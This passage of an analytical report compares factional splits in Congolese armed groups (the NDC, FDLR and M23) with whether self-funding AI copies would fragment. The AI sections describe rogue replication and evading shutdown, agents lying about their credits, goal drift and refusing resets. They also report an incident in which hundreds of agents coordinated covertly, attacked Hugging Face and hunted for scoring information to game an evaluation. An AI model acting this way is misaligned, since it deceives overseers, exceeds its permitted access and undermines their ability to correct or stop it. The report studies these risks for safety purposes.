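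The Nduma Defence of Congo (NDC) split without a comparable foreign army behind it. Ntabo Ntaberi Sheka, who had worked in the mineral trade, founded it in 2009 in Walikale, a territory rich in tin and gold. His deputy, Guidon Shimiray Mwissa, accused him of killing people from their own community, and left around 2014 to form the NDC-Rénové (NDC-R). The new group cooperated with the Congolese army and soon became much stronger than Sheka's.

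The NDC-R taxed mines and charged adults a monthly fee, giving them tokens as proof of payment. Like the CNDP's receipts, the tokens could help a leader check what his men had collected. Even so, the group split in July 2020, when Guidon's deputy, Gilbert Bwira, announced that he had removed Guidon, and the two sides fought. Guidon kept part of the force and later became a prominent Wazalendo leader.

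Deputies led both revolts, in a region where a breakaway group could live off mines and village fees. That fits the revenue argument, but Guidon gained much of his income after he left Sheka, when the army's cooperation helped him take over mining areas. The army's choice of partners may have mattered as much as the mines. Nobody has published accounts that show how much either deputy controlled before his revolt.

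### The FDLR's three factions

The Democratic Forces for the Liberation of Rwanda (FDLR) is a Hutu movement whose founders included perpetrators of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Umunota's *FDLR fragmented into three factions as UN report exposes changing structure* lists its three parts as FOCA, RUD and FPP, each with its own head. The UN report in that title is the UN Group of Experts' final report for 2026, which the group sent to the Security Council with its *5 June 2026 letter from the Group of Experts* (2026).

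RUD broke away in the mid-2000s after a dispute among the FDLR's leaders, well before the groups changed their names. Around early 2026, the FDLR leadership told its armed branches to rename themselves but keep the same commanders and structure, according to Kamanzi (2026), in *Rwandan FDLR Changes Name to Become Congolese Militia*. FOCA became the Jungle Battalion, RUD became FDP-R, and FPP kept its initials. Kamanzi quotes the UN experts' conclusion that the purpose was "to conceal their affiliation with the FDLR". The FDLR's name had become a liability, partly because the Congolese government had promised to dismantle the group.

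FOCA's commander, known as General Omega, still has a major role in decisions and negotiations involving all three branches. The branches are therefore better described as old factions that now cooperate than as a new split. There is also no sign in their finances of a recent break over money. The FDLR taxes communities under its influence, but the UN experts also report that the Congolese army delivered weapons to it by helicopter in March 2026.

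Both accounts come from Rwandan outlets, and Rwanda's government has an interest in portraying the FDLR as a single, dangerous organization. The fighters' own claims are no more reliable. FDLR commanders told the UN experts that they had more than 10,000 men, while one of the movement's special units claimed more than 20,000.

M23 may also be changing its name. Africanews reported that the UN experts had heard of discussions about restructuring and possibly renaming the movement. In November 2026, allAfrica's *Une dizaine de civils tués dans des affrontements FARDC-FRN à Kalehe* (2026) described Rwandan-backed rebels called the FRN fighting in Kalehe, where M23 had fought before. allAfrica's *De nouveaux affrontements opposent le FRN aux FARDC à Kalehe* (2026) gives the full name as the Front pour la refondation de la nation and reports new fighting there on 4 December. The FRN is probably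 M23 under a new name, but neither article confirms this. A researcher who counts armed groups by name could mistake the FRN for a splinter group.

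## Would AI copies that fund themselves split apart

An AI system that earns money could in principle rent computers, run copies of itself on them, and keep operating after its developer has lost control of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analyzed this scenario in 2024 as "rogue replication". If each copy earned enough to support itself, none would need the others' money, and they might stop acting together for the same reason that rebel commanders with their own revenue might. The works on AI cited in this section describe how such agents might earn money, multiply and change, but all comparisons with armed movements are this report's own inference.

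### Agents that pay for their own computing

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes autonomous replication as a combination of abilities: making money, acquiring computing resources, installing copies on new machines and adapting to obstacles. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, divide the path towards it into levels. An ordinary agent stops when its sponsor closes its account. An agent becomes self-funding when its expected revenue covers its costs, or

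E[R] ≥ C,

where C includes running the model, renting computers, buying outside services, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. Whoever owns the machine can still switch the agent off, however much money it has. It escapes this weakness only by setting up copies elsewhere, and the family of copies survives if it adds members faster than others shut them down. At the highest level, the agents also revise their own tools and strategies.

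In April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of partial examples of AI agents funding themselves but no complete one. They cite a developer whose agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model whose maker put its running cost at about a dollar an hour. Running continuously for a week would cost about $168, so an agent with those earnings and that running cost would make about $32. However, the two figures come from different systems, and the calculation leaves out fees and failures. Qu and colleagues also cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects, but models have improved so much since then that the result is a poor guide to what they could earn now.

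Researchers have also tested agents as shopkeepers. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine. Each task was simple, but performance often deteriorated over long runs. *AutoVend* (2026) lists many successors, including a version that lasts a simulated year, an arena where agents run competing machines, and simulations of online stores and a supermarket. Such tests can show whether an agent can run a business, but not whether it would share the profits with its copies. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that leading agents have already tried to copy themselves in controlled evaluations.

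### Who would hold the money

The argument that self-funding copies would drift apart has four premises: each copy holds its own income, can survive alone, is hard for the others to monitor, and develops different goals from theirs. If all four hold, a copy has the means and a reason to leave, and little to fear from leaving.

The copies may not have independent incomes at first. Qu and colleagues describe several possible arrangements. Each copy could keep its own wallet and all its earnings, or all the copies could share one wallet that the developer set up. In a mixed arrangement, which they call taxation, each copy keeps a private wallet and sends part of any surplus above a threshold to a second wallet that it shares with the developer. They expect the arrangements that profit the developer to appear before full independence. The tax resembles a commander's remittance, but it goes to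 a human outside the group rather than to a leading copy. If the developer disappeared, the copies would have no leader to pay unless they chose one.

Digital income is also harder to claim than a mine. A commander collects the revenue from a gold mine because his men surround it. Copies with the same skills can do the same freelance job from any rented machine, so no copy can easily keep the work for itself, and they may bid against one another for it. A copy can, however, keep sole control of a customer account with a good reputation or the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet. Anyone with the key can spend the money, so if a hundred copies share it, any one of them can empty the wallet. If only one copy has it, that copy controls the group's finances, much as Jonas Savimbi controlled UNITA's diamonds.

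### Whether a copy could survive alone

A family of copies can survive even if each copy lasts only a short time. For example, it grows if it adds four copies a week and loses three. But this growth doesn't show that a particular copy could manage without the rest, which the argument about commanders assumes.

Irregular income gives copies a reason to stay together. Suppose a copy needs 10 a week, has no savings, and earns either 30 or nothing, with equal probability. Alone, it runs out of money in half of all weeks. Ten such copies that pool their earnings need 100 and fall short only when three or fewer of them earn anything, which happens in about 17% of weeks. This insurance adds to the value of membership in the stay-or-leave inequality.

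Pooling helps much less when every copy gets its money from the same source, since one website's policy change could ruin them all at once. Qu and colleagues report that most of today's partly independent agents rely on a single source of money, typically selling novelty cryptocurrencies.

Copying would also make it easier for a dissident AI to leave its group. A dissident commander needs soldiers who will follow him out of the movement, whereas a copy with savings can make its own followers. But the group can replace a departing copy just as easily, so a dissident copy would have less bargaining power inside the group than a commander who is hard to replace.

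### What copies can learn about one another

Agents that run on the same model can still deceive one another about money. In *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), ten agents lived in each of five simulated towns for 15 days, with the same rules and more than 120 tools. Agents held computing credits, which they could give away or steal, and an agent that ran out of energy died. In four of the towns, all ten agents ran on one model, though they had different roles.

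All ten agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived. They committed no assaults, thefts or arson, and cast 98% of their votes in favour of the proposal. But the credit records show that they lied 18 times about what they owned. Usually, an agent that still had credits to spend announced that it had none left and would shut down unless another agent sent it one.

This is the closest experimental parallel to a commander who under-reports his takings. The agents agreed on almost every vote and still hid income from one another, so public agreement is poor evidence of honest accounting. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run for each town and warn that the numbers varied between runs.

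Outside a simulation, digital money could be easier to audit than gold, because many cryptocurrencies publish every payment. A copy could get around this by opening a second wallet unknown to the others. But copies can check on one another in a way that commanders cannot, by asking what they would do in another copy's position. The answer should be fairly reliable as long as the two have not changed much since they were identical.

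### Whether copies come to want different things

Copies of an AI model begin with the same weights, the numbers set during training. This may help keep them united, as socialization does for members of an armed movement. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) offers some support for this idea. It tested 529 pairings of models in four games and found more cooperation between models whose internal workings were more alike. The games were short, so they don't show whether similar models would still cooperate after a year of separate work.

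The simulated towns show that shared weights do not guarantee peace. Ten agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast were all dead within four days, after a burst of violence and arson. Agents with the same weights can also behave differently. In the fifth town, which mixed four models, violent acts, thefts and arson made up 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6% of the actions of the three agents running on Gemini 3 Flash. The surroundings also mattered. Such acts made up 4.6% of actions in the all-Grok town but only 0.4% of the Grok agents' actions in the mixed one.

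Other researchers have studied goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its instructions. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) found that every agent tested tended to drift more over long tasks and under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. The agents managed a simulated share portfolio for maximum profit while messages urged them to favour companies with low emissions. In ten 30-step runs per model, the newer models showed almost no drift.

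That resistance often broke down when a new model took over from an older one that had already drifted. Several models continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across settings. A copy that hands its records to another could therefore pass on its drift. In another test, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its instructions to put emissions first. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. If a leading copy sent the same order to copies with different histories, some might follow it while others continued as before.

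Copies of an AI model can drift from their instructions together, without coming to disagree with one another. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three models 12 programming tasks in a row, with ten runs for each condition. The code contained comments with arguments against the instructions. GPT-5 mini barely drifted when the instructions put security above efficiency, but when they put efficiency first, it was breaking them in every run by the ninth task. It moved towards security, a value it already held strongly. Copies of one model start with the same values, so similar pressure should push them the same way.

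Different experiences are more likely to divide them. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models stored memories of a user's impatience, thrift or appetite for risk, then gave them tasks where those traits should not have mattered. Across 105 scenarios, the memories worsened the models' choices at rates of 38% to 83%, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. A copy that had worked for impatient clients might thus behave differently from one that had worked for cautious clients. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes simulations in which agents diverged from their starting behaviour faster when their experiences varied more. The divergence became significant after roughly 1,000 interactions, which the survey treats as an order of magnitude. Copies doing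 the same kind of work should therefore stay alike for longer than copies doing different kinds.

A group of copies could try to reset a member that had changed, which no rebel leader can do to a commander. *Layered Mutability* (2026) suggests that a partial reset may not be enough. In one run, researchers restored an agent's original description of itself, but its answers still differed from those of an unaltered agent. Its accumulated memories may have caused the difference, but the way it was measured could also explain it. Erasing a copy's memories as well would discard whatever it had learned about its customers. A copy that rents its own machine could also refuse to be reset.

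### Goals that refer to the copy itself

A commander resents handing over money because he wants it for himself, but an AI copy might not. Suppose two copies both try to make as much money as possible for the same developer. One has a surplus of 100, and the other could turn that 100 into 150. The first copy loses nothing it cares about by sending the money, so it has no reason to quarrel over its share or to leave.

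Now suppose that each copy's goal is to keep itself running. The two goals are worded identically, but each refers to a different copy, so they conflict if there is only enough money for one machine. Identical weights do not prevent this conflict, and may even guarantee that both copies compete equally hard for the machine. Qu and colleagues assume that developers fix the agents' goals, and give long-term survival and sustained revenue as typical examples. Both goals could refer to a single copy or to the whole family of copies. A copy that takes "survival" to mean the family's would give up its machine for a more productive copy, while one that takes it to mean its own would not.

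Copies might compete even if they had no wish to survive. Wiblin, a podcaster who discussed a May 2026 METR report, says AI models try to grab extra computing power because their training rewards them for solving the assigned problem by any means available. Two copies with different customers could then try to take the same computers for different jobs.

Selection could also change a population of copies without any of them changing its goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that copies which earn more, hide better or resist interference will replace the others. The same should be true of copies that keep their money. Suppose 10 copies out of 100 spend their whole surplus on making more copies, and the other 90 give half of theirs to joint projects. If the 10 multiply by 10% a month and the 90 by 5%, the descendants of the 10 will be in the majority after four years. This requires that new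 copies inherit the tendency to keep or share money, through their instructions, memories or further training, and that the joint projects don't help copies multiply. If the projects protected contributors from being shut down, the copies that shared might stay in the majority.

### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

The largest known case of unauthorized coordination among AI copies occurred in July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that the company meant to keep apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model. The agents did not have to earn anything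 because OpenAI supplied their computing budgets, so the incident does not test whether copies that fund themselves would split apart.

It does show how readily copies can cooperate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days and divided the work among themselves. METR noticed no free-riders, agents that used the others' work while working only for themselves. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own tasks. Many wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to help their "peers" or the "collective".

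Common interest may explain more of this than generosity does. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and believed they needed to learn how the evaluation scored them. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 were looking for information about the scoring, and 21 cited helping the others as a reason. AI agents classified these reasons, and METR had no time to check the classification in detail. A researcher told METR that some of the agents' training had taught them to collaborate. If so, the incident is partly evidence about the effects of training, as with the CNDP's recruits, and not only about how copies with identical weights behave.

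Some of the sacrifices were also small. Organizers looked for agents with little budget left, and argued that agents whose own tasks already seemed to have failed had nothing to lose by helping. At least one agent withdrew from a risky experiment after estimating that the danger to its own task outweighed the benefit to the others. A self-funding copy has no fixed deadline, so it would lose all its future income by making the same sacrifice.

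Agents with large budgets are the closest thing in the incident to rich commanders, and some of them did more for the group. The agent that founded the board passed its notes to another that had the same task and far more budget left. That second agent became a leading organizer, and while it was active it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. But OpenAI gave it that budget for a single task, and it had no business to protect and paid no share of its earnings to anyone.

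Cooperation was far from perfect even over a few days. Agents ignored requests to wait and interfered with one another's work. Some began to sign their messages after one agent impersonated another by mistake. At least one judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. METR relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and warned that these AI readers may have exaggerated how well coordinated the group was.

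The incident is therefore evidence that copies with similar tasks can quickly form a large group when someone else funds them. A better test of the revenue premise would start with copies that already cooperate, let some earn and keep much more than others, and record whether the rich ones contribute less, hide income or leave. The simulated towns had private credits but lacked lasting businesses, and the simulated shops lack a common cause.

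### What division would mean for stopping them

If self-funding copies did split, they might be less able to carry out large projects. METR believes the July agents reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. If the 700 attackers had belonged to ten groups that kept their discoveries secret, each group would have had to repeat much of the others' work. Rival groups might also expose one another to the authorities, as defectors from rebel movements often do.

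However, division would also make the copies harder to shut down. Qu and colleagues point out that if the copies share a wallet, the developer can stop them from operating or multiplying by withdrawing the money. A court could cut off every copy's income at once by freezing that wallet, but if there were 700 separate wallets, the authorities would have to find each one.

Bargaining would become harder, as it does in a civil war with many factions, because one group's promise to stop copying itself would not bind the others. A group that kept such a promise might also lose customers to groups that had made none. A united family of copies would be a more dangerous opponent, but it could make an agreement that covered all its members.

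Unlike rebel factions, hostile groups of copies would still run on nearly the same weights, so if the authorities found a way to detect or disable one group, it might work on all of them until they had changed themselves enough.

Competition could also make the copies behave worse. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent which tries to maximize revenue may discover that illegal work pays better. A united group could forbid fraud to avoid attracting attention, and cut off shared funds to members that broke the rule. Copies that funded themselves would have less to fear from losing that money.
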